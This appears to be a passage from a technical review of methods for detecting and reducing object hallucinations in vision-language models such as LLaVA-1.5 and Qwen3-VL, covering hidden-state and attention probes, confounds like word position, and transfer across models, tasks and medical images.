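ResOT improved captions far more than yes-no answers. On AMBER, another set of annotated images, the share of LLaVA-1.5 captions with a hallucination fell from 35.4% to 25.1%, while the share of annotated objects they mentioned barely changed, from 48.7% to 48.2%, so ResOT doesn't seem to work mainly by making captions name fewer objects. When both methods had only 50 calibration pairs, ResOT still beat Nullu on CHAIR_S. Its main drawback is that it runs at every token, which made LLaVA-1.5 about 19% slower.

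Zhao and colleagues also compared versions of the method on LLaVA-1.5. Applying the same kind of repair in a random subspace left CHAIR_S at 51.6%, so the choice of directions matters. Suppressing the components in ResOT's subspace lowered it to 37.8%. Shifting only their average lowered it to 32.0%, which achieved 87% of the full method's reduction.

This fits poorly with Ali and colleagues' conclusion, from experiments on MiniGPT-4, that hallucination is not primarily a constant shift. Subtracting the mean difference lowered CHAIR_S only from 23% to 22%, while their filter lowered it to 13%. But they chose the filter's exponent on validation images and did not tune the strength of the subtraction. The ResOT result suggests that a mean shift can reduce hallucination much more in a well-chosen subspace, although the two experiments also used different models and layers.

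### Fewer hallucinations don't prove detection

An edit can lower a model's CHAIR score even if the edited direction can't be used to detect hallucinations. Suppose half of a model's captions contain exactly one hallucinated object, and an edit makes the model drop a quarter of all object mentions at random. CHAIR_S falls from 50% to 37.5%, although the edit removes real and hallucinated objects at the same rate. CHAIR_I doesn't change in this example, but it would also fall if the edit mostly removed mentions from the ends of captions, where hallucinations are more common.

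Testing detection means scoring real and hallucinated examples with the direction and measuring the AUROC. Zhao and colleagues did something close to this for whole captions. They fitted subspaces on 4,000 pairs and tested them on the other 1,000. LDA separated faithful from hallucinated captions with an AUROC of 0.954 at layer 16, and the AUROC in a subspace like Nullu's was 0.867. Both values are high, but the captions' different origins could explain part of them. A classifier given only the caption text would show how much. The result also doesn't show whether the directions can identify the hallucinated object within a caption.

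### Detection from attention, with 50 tokens per class

*Role-Break in Attention Heads* detects individual hallucinated tokens, but from attention instead of hidden states. Each attention head distributes its attention over the earlier tokens. The method adds up the shares that go to the system prompt, the image, the user's text and the model's own output so far. These four shares total 1, so three numbers are enough to describe them. One of the three is

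√(2/3) · log(image / √(system × user)).

If a head gives 40% of its attention to the image and 10% each to the system prompt and the user's text, this number is 0.816 × log 4 ≈ 1.13. If all three get 20%, it is 0.

The method subtracts from each number its average over faithful tokens, then divides by the standard deviation. LLaVA-1.5-7B has 1,024 heads, so each token has 3,072 features, three per head, which go into a logistic regression with an L2 penalty. The probe's direction lies in the space of attention features, so we can't infer from its results how many labels a hidden-state direction needs.

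Training on 50 faithful and 50 hallucinated tokens gave an AUROC of 0.936. This rose to 0.956 with 500 tokens per class and 0.969 with the full training set of about 2,400 per class. The first result is impressive for so few labels, but the test covered only LLaVA-1.5-7B on POPE. The researchers also supplied both "Yes" and "No" as answers to every question, rather than letting the model choose, and labelled the wrong one hallucinated.

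The paper's controls show that the detector is not just picking up whether the model answered "Yes" or "No". A probe given only that word had an AUROC of 0.500, and the full detector still reached about 0.97 when tested on only "Yes" answers or only "No" answers. A baseline given only the object's name would be a useful addition, because POPE's absent objects are often common ones.

On the same model and benchmark, the output-probability baseline reached an AUROC of 0.933 without any labels, so the first 50 labelled examples per class added almost nothing. The attention probe's advantage over output probability was much larger on captions that the model wrote itself. With full training, the probe reached 0.929 for COCO objects, compared with 0.884 for a probe on last-layer hidden states and 0.486 for output probability. The paper tested small calibration sets only on POPE, so it does not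 show how many labels a caption detector needs.

### A hidden-state direction fitted without labels

Wang and Lai fit a direction to hidden states using 100 to 200 unlabelled images. Their method, CLOSE, generates its own provisional labels:

1. Have the model caption the images, and record the hidden state at the first token of each object mention.
2. Calculate four warning signs for each mention: how little its hidden state changes when a plain grey image replaces the photograph, how unusual it is compared with mentions in other images, how far the text's hidden states have drifted from those of the image, and how uncertain a late layer is about the next word.
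3. Rank the mentions on each sign and add up the ranks. Label the most suspicious 12.5% hallucinated and the least suspicious 50% real, and leave out the rest.
4. Fit a logistic regression to the hidden states. Use its ranking, combined with the original one, to assign new labels, and refit ten times.

The fitting uses no labels, but developing the method did. Wang and Lai chose the layers using 1,000 COCO and 160 AMBER images with marked objects, and also set the other parameters on development data. Using any layer between 40% and 60% of the model's depth for the direction lowered the complete detector's AUROC by at most 0.004.

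The complete detector combines the direction with the model's answer to "Is there a [object] in this image?", asked separately for each object. It ranks mentions by both scores and gives the answer a weight of 0.7 and the direction 0.3. These are the AUROCs for telling hallucinated mentions from real ones:

| Model and images | Direction alone | Asking the model | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, COCO | 0.901 | 0.926 | 0.949 |
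| LLaVA-1.5-7B, AMBER | 0.882 | 0.938 | 0.947 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, COCO | 0.918 | 0.956 | 0.968 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, AMBER | 0.888 | 0.941 | 0.949 |

Asking the model did better than using the direction in every case and needs no calibration set. Adding the direction to the model's answers still improved results by 0.008 to 0.023, so the direction contains some information that the answers lack. It is most useful for objects that the model wrongly confirms when asked, which made up 38% to 56% of its hallucinations.

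CLOSE also uses these scores while the model writes. When an object's risk is too high, it goes back, blocks the word and lets the model continue. With a target of refusing 20% of mentions, hallucinated objects in 500 LLaVA-1.5 captions fell from 431 to 183, and real ones from 1,232 to 1,198. Asking the model without using the direction left 210 hallucinated and 1,176 real objects, so the direction improved both numbers. A 50% target left 19 hallucinated objects but removed a third of the real ones. POPE scores didn't change, because a yes-no answer contains no object name for CLOSE to check.

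Word position is a possible confound. Hallucinations become more common later in a caption, and so does drift away from the image, one of the four warning signs. On LLaVA-1.5, drift had an AUROC of 0.72 over all mentions but hardly separated real from hallucinated mentions at similar positions. A direction trained on labels that depend partly on drift may therefore measure, to some extent, how late a word appears. Comparing the direction with a score based on position alone, or testing it only on mentions from the same part of a caption, would show how much of its AUROC comes from position.

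## Testing visual directions on new images and tasks

A visual direction may have to score new photographs, answers in a new format, another model's hidden states, other kinds of image such as X-rays, or text without an image. Few published tests of these changes use a single direction. Most use small neural networks, ready-made scores or edits to the model, so they are only indirect evidence of how well a difference-of-means direction would transfer.

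### New photographs and the position of a word

Studies of image captions usually test a detector on photographs that were not used to fit it, but these often come from the same collection, COCO. A detector may do well on this test while relying little on what the photographs show. Hallucinated objects tend to appear late in a caption, so the number of tokens before a word is by itself a usable score for detecting them.

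*Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* measured how usable. Six models described 5,000 COCO photographs, and seven existing methods scored the first mention of each object. Two of the methods use only output probabilities. The other five use internal signals:

- **Internal Confidence:** how strongly the hidden states of the image predict the word
- **Contextual Lens:** the highest cosine similarity between the word's hidden state and those of the image
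- **GLSim:** a weighted average of the word's similarity to the most relevant parts of the image and to the end of the prompt
- **SVAR:** the total attention from the word to the image, where less attention means more risk
- **PAS:** the total attention from the word to the earlier part of the caption, where more attention means more risk.

None of the five fits a direction to labelled examples, although for some models the researchers used labelled images to choose settings such as the layer. The table compares the AUROCs of the five with that of word position.

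| Model | Word position | SVAR | Best of the five internal methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.834 | 0.811 | 0.840 (PAS) |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0.832 | 0.814 | 0.834 (PAS) |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 0.885 | 0.887 | 0.891 (PAS) |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.739 | 0.793 | 0.793 (SVAR) |
| InternVL2-8B | 0.770 | 0.810 | 0.810 (SVAR) |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.722 | 0.762 | 0.802 (GLSim) |

Word position averaged 0.797, and SVAR, the internal method with the highest average, reached 0.813. Dividing the position by the caption's length raised the baseline to 0.805, but the length is available only once the caption is finished. Position did almost as well as the best internal method in the first three models, which all build on the language model Vicuna, but scored 0.04 to 0.08 below the best method in the other three.

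### Removing and replacing the earlier sentences

Similar AUROCs don't prove that the internal methods rely on position. To find out, the study edited the captions and scored the same words again:

1. Take an object mentioned in the fifth sentence of a caption or later, and record its score.
2. Delete all the complete sentences before it and recompute the score. The word is now near the start, but the model has also lost the content of those sentences.
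3. Go back to the original caption and replace each of those sentences with filler of about the same length, such as a remark that the composition is balanced. Recompute the score.

Replacement removes most of the content but hardly changes the word's position. If deletion lowers a score by 1 and replacement lowers it by 0.3, position accounts for about 70% of the drop. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, position's share was about 20% for Contextual Lens, 67% for GLSim, 93% for SVAR and 98% for PAS. Internal Confidence didn't change, because it uses only the hidden states of the image, which come before the caption.

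The high shares for SVAR and PAS are unsurprising, because the attention from a word adds up to 1. Suppose a head spreads its attention evenly over 600 image and prompt tokens and the caption so far. The caption receives 3% of the attention after 20 caption tokens and 20% after 150. PAS goes up and the image's share goes down as the caption grows, whether or not the next object is real.

The filler is not perfectly neutral because it still describes a picture in general terms and sometimes repeats itself. The percentages also apply to only one model, and the internal methods depended less on position in Qwen3-VL, InternVL2 and Gemma 4.

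A second check kept each caption and its labels but replaced the photograph with a plain grey image. A score that relies on the photograph should then drop to chance. For LLaVA-1.5-13B, Internal Confidence and the two output-probability methods dropped to chance, and Contextual Lens and GLSim ended just above it. SVAR and PAS hardly changed, so they were detecting hallucinations without using the photograph. However, SVAR got worse without the photograph in Qwen3-VL and Gemma 4, and PAS got worse in InternVL2.

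The study also used the grey image to divide the hallucinations into two groups. If the model still predicts the hallucinated word when the grey image replaces the photograph, the error probably comes from the text alone. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, every internal method beat the output-probability methods on these errors, by 0.12 to 0.24 in average precision. On the remaining errors, which depend on the image, output probabilities did about as well as the internal methods. The internal methods' usual advantage on caption benchmarks therefore comes mostly from errors that the model would make without the photograph.

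### Captions that begin with the small objects

Position is a warning sign because models usually describe large, obvious objects first and small, uncertain ones later. The study reversed this order by asking for the smallest and least noticeable objects first, as an aid for people with poor eyesight might. To keep the comparison fair, it scored only objects that appeared in both the new and ordinary captions.

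On LLaVA-1.5-13B, SVAR and PAS fell almost to chance. Word position did no better than output probabilities, and the three methods based on hidden states now did better than the two based on attention. The photographs and the model were unchanged, so one new sentence in the prompt reduced performance more than thousands of new photographs had. The drop was also large for LLaVA-1.5-7B and InstructBLIP, but smaller for the three newer models.

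A fitted direction could fail in the same way. A hidden state can reflect how much text precedes it, and in ordinary captions the amount of preceding text predicts the label, so a probe could rely on it. Testing on more captions of the same kind would not reveal this. Anyone who fits a visual direction can repeat the deletion, replacement and small-objects tests on it without refitting it.

It is also worth checking whether the direction adds anything to position. The study did this for its ready-made scores by fitting logistic regressions on 5,000 training photographs and testing them on 5,000 others. These are the results for LLaVA-1.5-13B:

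| Scores in the regression | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Word position | 0.51 |
| and SVAR, PAS | 0.53 |
| and Contextual Lens, GLSim | 0.61 |
| and Internal Confidence | 0.66 |
| and output probabilities | 0.71 |

The two attention scores added almost nothing to position, but the other internal scores and the output probabilities all helped, so internal signals can contain information beyond position.

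### From yes-or-no questions to captions

A yes-or-no answer is a single word, so a probe fitted to such answers can't learn to flag words just because they come late in a caption. It is therefore useful to test whether a probe fitted to questions also works on captions. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *VIB-Probe*, using a probe that takes the output of every attention head in every layer, compresses it to 256 numbers and applies a linear classifier.

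The compression is meant to discard details that matter only in the training data. For the head outputs v, the probe computes an average and a variance for each of the 256 numbers, and during training it draws the numbers z at random from these distributions. Training minimises

classification loss + β · KL(q(z|v) ‖ N(0, I)).

The KL term measures how far the distribution q of the numbers is from a standard normal distribution, which does not depend on the input. Keeping information about v raises this term, so it lowers the total loss only if it reduces the classification loss by more than the weighted increase in the KL term. The KL term's weight, β, is at most 0.0003.

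Before changing the task, Zhang and colleagues tested the probes on photographs they had rotated, blurred, brightened or darkened. The table gives AUROCs for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The hidden-state probe is a small classifier on the last layer.

| Method | POPE, original | POPE, altered | Captions, original | Captions, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIB-Probe | 0.965 | 0.888 | 0.752 | 0.738 |
| Hidden-state probe | 0.947 | 0.769 | 0.723 | 0.632 |
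| Output entropy | 0.774 | 0.531 | 0.589 | 0.510 |

VIB-Probe lost the least. Part of every loss may come from the model rather than the probe, because blurring a cup makes it harder for the model to recognise. Refitting the probes on altered photographs would show how much of the loss is avoidable.

To test transfer to new tasks, Zhang and colleagues trained the probes on the part of POPE that asks about common absent objects. They applied them unchanged to COCO captions and to M-HalDetect, a set of detailed image descriptions in which experts marked the inaccurate passages. On M-HalDetect, the hidden-state probe's performance fell by 32.4%. VIB-Probe's fell by less, though its losses appear only in a graph. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the compression keeps a signal that doesn't depend on the dataset.

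The 32.4% figure appears to compare M-HalDetect with POPE. If so, much of the gap arises because M-HalDetect is harder, not because the probe fails to transfer. When Zhang and colleagues trained the hidden-state probe on M-HalDetect, its average precision was 0.698, compared with 0.945 on POPE, a drop of 26% with no transfer involved. For VIB-Probe, the same drop is 15%, from 0.970 to 0.824. VIB-Probe would therefore show a smaller gap even if both probes transferred equally well. Comparing each transferred probe with the same kind of probe trained on M-HalDetect would separate the effect of transfer from the difficulty of the dataset.

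VIB-Probe also received more input than the hidden-state probe, because it used all 32 layers instead of one. Restricting VIB-Probe to the last eight layers lowered its average precision on M-HalDetect from 0.824 to 0.594, and removing the KL term lowered it to 0.719. Both results come from probes trained and tested on M-HalDetect, so they show that the compression helps on familiar data. Testing the claim about transfer would require the same comparison after training on POPE.

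### New photographs and a new model together

In *TruthPrInt*, Duan, Kong and colleagues (2025) changed the photographs and the model at the same time. They had MiniGPT-4 describe images from the CC-Sbu-Align collection and labelled an object hallucinated if the image's reference description didn't mention it. This rule will mislabel some real objects, since a description rarely lists everything. They trained a small neural network on hidden states from layer 16, taken at the token before each object, so that the detector could flag a hallucination before the model wrote it.

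On images from the same collection, the detector caught about a fifth of hallucinated objects while wrongly flagging 1% of real ones. About one object word in ten was hallucinated, so in 1,000 object words the detector would flag about 20 of the 100 hallucinated ones and 9 of the 900 real ones. About 70% of its warnings would be correct.

Applied directly to another model's hidden states on COCO photographs, the detector transferred poorly. Duan and colleagues therefore added an alignment step, ComnHallu:

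1. Collect hidden states from the training model and the new model. No labels are needed for the new model. Centre each set and scale every hidden state to length 1.
2. In each set, find the 64 perpendicular directions along which the hidden states vary most. Put them into the columns of K_train and K_new.
3. Train the detector on the 64 scores K_trainᵀh. For a hidden state h from the new model, use K_trainᵀK_newK_newᵀh instead.

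The last formula keeps only the part of h that lies in the new model's main subspace, then scores it on the training model's directions. Unlike OmniProbe, ComnHallu doesn't need both models to read the same responses, but it can't match up information that the models store in different positions. It can only remove variation that they don't share. For example, if one model's hidden states vary mainly along (1, 0) and the other's along (0, 1), every converted score is zero.

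Duan and colleagues report that the detector still flagged hallucinated objects far more often than real ones after alignment, and they take this as evidence that several models share a truthful direction. They show these detection results only in a graph, and the numerical results come from using the detector to change captions. When the detector flags an object, the model goes back to the word in the sentence it was least confident about, replaces that word with its next choice and continues from there. The table gives CHAIR_S, the share of captions with a hallucinated object, for detectors trained on MiniGPT-4.

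| Model that writes the captions | Ordinary captions | With TruthPrInt | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 29.5% | 16.9% | 43% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 19.6% | 10.3% | 47% |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 23.6% | 11.1% | 53% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 12.0% | 6.2% | 48% |
| InternVL-2.5-8B | 13.2% | 3.2% | 76% |

These reductions are large, and captions of different lengths still named about as many objects as before. But the reduction was smallest for MiniGPT-4, the only model whose hidden states the detector was trained on. Either the detector transferred perfectly, or much of the benefit comes from going back and rewriting, which might help even with a poor detector. Triggering the same number of rewrites at random object words would distinguish between these explanations.

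The paper's confidence figures add to the doubt. Duan and colleagues say that low-confidence words often precede hallucinated objects, and they go back to such words for that reason. But in their figures, the lowest confidence earlier in the sentence averaged 0.39 before MiniGPT-4's hallucinated objects and 0.31 before its real ones, so confidence was lower before the real objects. The other two models showed the same pattern.

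They also present Qwen2-VL as evidence that the method works when hidden states differ in length. The product K_newᵀK_train is undefined when the lengths differ, so the Qwen2-VL experiment must have used an additional step that the paper doesn't describe. Shi and colleagues could apply the method only to a model with hidden states of equal length, and they got a weak result.

*Robustness of Internal Signals* also includes a small test in which one model wrote the captions and another read them. Among four models, GLSim always worked worst when Qwen3-VL read the captions, and Contextual Lens always worked worst when Gemma 4 did, whichever model had written them. The study draws no firm conclusion, but the pattern suggests that a score's quality depends more on the model that supplies the hidden states than on the text. Anyone using a visual score with a new model should therefore test it on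 that model, even if the captions stay the same.

### Medical images, video and other inputs

None of the studies in this section fits a direction on photographs and then uses it to detect hallucinations in medical scans, satellite images or scanned documents. The closest medical evidence comes from probes that were refitted for each type of question.

In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) studied what they call mirages, answers that a model gives with an image but would also give without it. They labelled an answer a mirage if the model repeated it in similar words without the image, and a non-mirage if the model then said that it couldn't tell. To reduce differences in wording, they rephrased each question several times and paired a mirage with a non-mirage for the same image.

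The table gives the accuracy of logistic regression on hidden states for radiology questions (VQA-RAD) and medical exam questions (MedXpertQA). The last column gives the accuracy of a simple classifier that uses only the answer text. Guessing would give 50%.

| Model and questions | Hidden states | Text only |
|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5-2B, radiology | 75.0% | 61.9% |
| Ovis2.5-2B, medical exam | 68.0% | 66.7% |
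| Qwen3-VL-32B, radiology | 72.0% | 59.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, medical exam | 57.2% | 45.5% |

The hidden-state scores are slightly too high because Ben-Levi and colleagues used test results to choose among three ways of averaging over tokens. The probes still clearly beat the text classifier on radiology, so the hidden states probably contain some information about whether the model is using the scan.

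This differs from detecting hallucinations, because a mirage can be correct and a model can process a scan but still misinterpret it. The experiment also doesn't measure transfer, because Ben-Levi and colleagues trained a new probe for each set of questions.

Another of their probes, which used the difference between hidden states with and without the image, reached 97.4% on radiology with Ovis. This figure needs caution because the run without the image also supplies the label. If the model replies in that run that it can't see a scan, the probe may just be detecting that reply.

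A direction from photographs may also fail on scans because the errors can differ. In descriptions of photographs, the usual error is to mention an object that isn't there. A radiology report can also wrongly state that something is absent, as in "No focal consolidation" when the X-ray shows one. Object labels from captions contain no examples of this error. *Visually Irrelevant Hallucinations in Medical Vision-Language Models* (Zou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) includes such negative statements in its definition of a hallucination.

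For each phrase in a report, Zou and colleagues' detector, CLEAR, finds the relevant region of the scan, alters it, has the model write the report again and measures what changed. On chest X-ray reports, its average precision was 0.902, compared with 0.851 for the best earlier method. CLEAR doesn't use hidden states, so it gives no evidence about directions, but it is a better starting point for someone who needs a medical detector now because it was tested on medical images.

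For video, there is one indirect test. Ali and colleagues fitted their filter to pairs of image captions and applied it to Gemma3-4B on TempCompass, a benchmark about events in short videos. Average scores rose on all four kinds of task:

- from 54.2 to 58.5 for matching captions to videos
- from 14.5 to 23.4 for writing captions
- from 37.1 to 38.9 for multiple-choice questions
- from 18.4 to 24.0 for yes-or-no questions.

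The last result is odd because guessing on yes-or-no questions should give about 50 if the benchmark scores each question separately. A score of 18.4 suggests that many answers failed for another reason, such as their format. The filter may have affected that problem instead of the model's understanding of the video. On multiple-choice questions about the order of events, the score fell from 37.1 to 31.8. TempCompass measures understanding of time in general, so higher scores don't show that the model hallucinated less.

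### Between text and images

The largest change is between text and images, which Ali and colleagues tested both ways with Gemma3-4B. They fitted one filter to text-only examples from HaluEval and measured its effect on image captions. They fitted another to image captions and measured its effect on TruthfulQA, scored as the share of questions for which the model gives the best answer the highest probability. For comparison, they ran the same tests with Nullu, which removes the main directions completely.

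| Fitted on | Measured on | Unedited | Nullu | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval text | CHAIR_S (lower is better) | 0.328 | 0.284 | 0.266 |
| HaluEval text | CHAIR_I (lower is better) | 0.080 | 0.073 | 0.064 |
| Image captions | TruthfulQA (higher is better) | 0.248 | 0.244 | 0.301 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that the filter captures biases not limited to one dataset or one of the two kinds of input. The results are interesting because the text examples contain no images, so the filter can't have learned anything about particular objects in photographs.

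They are also uncertain. If the caption test used 500 photographs, as the paper's main tests did, the fall from 0.328 to 0.266 amounts to a difference of 31 captions. Its standard error would be about 0.03, or somewhat less because both versions described the same photographs. The paper gives no error bars for this experiment. The unedited Gemma3-4B had a CHAIR_S of 0.357 in another of the paper's experiments, which is higher than the 0.328 here by almost half the size of the fall. TruthfulQA has about five options per question, so guessing would be right a little over 20% of the time. The model was only slightly better than that before the edit, and it was still wrong on 70% of questions after it.

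Even if both effects are real, they show only that an edit fitted on one kind of input changed this model's output on another, not that hallucinations in text and captions have the same direction. With an exponent of 40, the filter is a strong edit that can affect captions in many ways. In the earlier Gemma experiment, the filter made the model name fewer objects, most of them real, and Ali and colleagues don't report object counts for the text-fitted filter. A control filter fitted to pairs of texts that differ in style but not in truth would show how much any edit of this strength lowers CHAIR.

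The comparison with Nullu also makes a simple shared direction less likely. Nullu lowered CHAIR_S but slightly worsened TruthfulQA scores. It should have improved both if the main differences between hallucinated and truthful examples had the same directions for text and images.

A direct test would fit a direction on text-only examples, then use it, without editing the model, to separate hallucinated objects from real ones that appear in the same part of image captions. Comparing this direction with one fitted on captions would show how much of the signal transfers. Repeating the test in several models would show whether the result is specific to Gemma3-4B.
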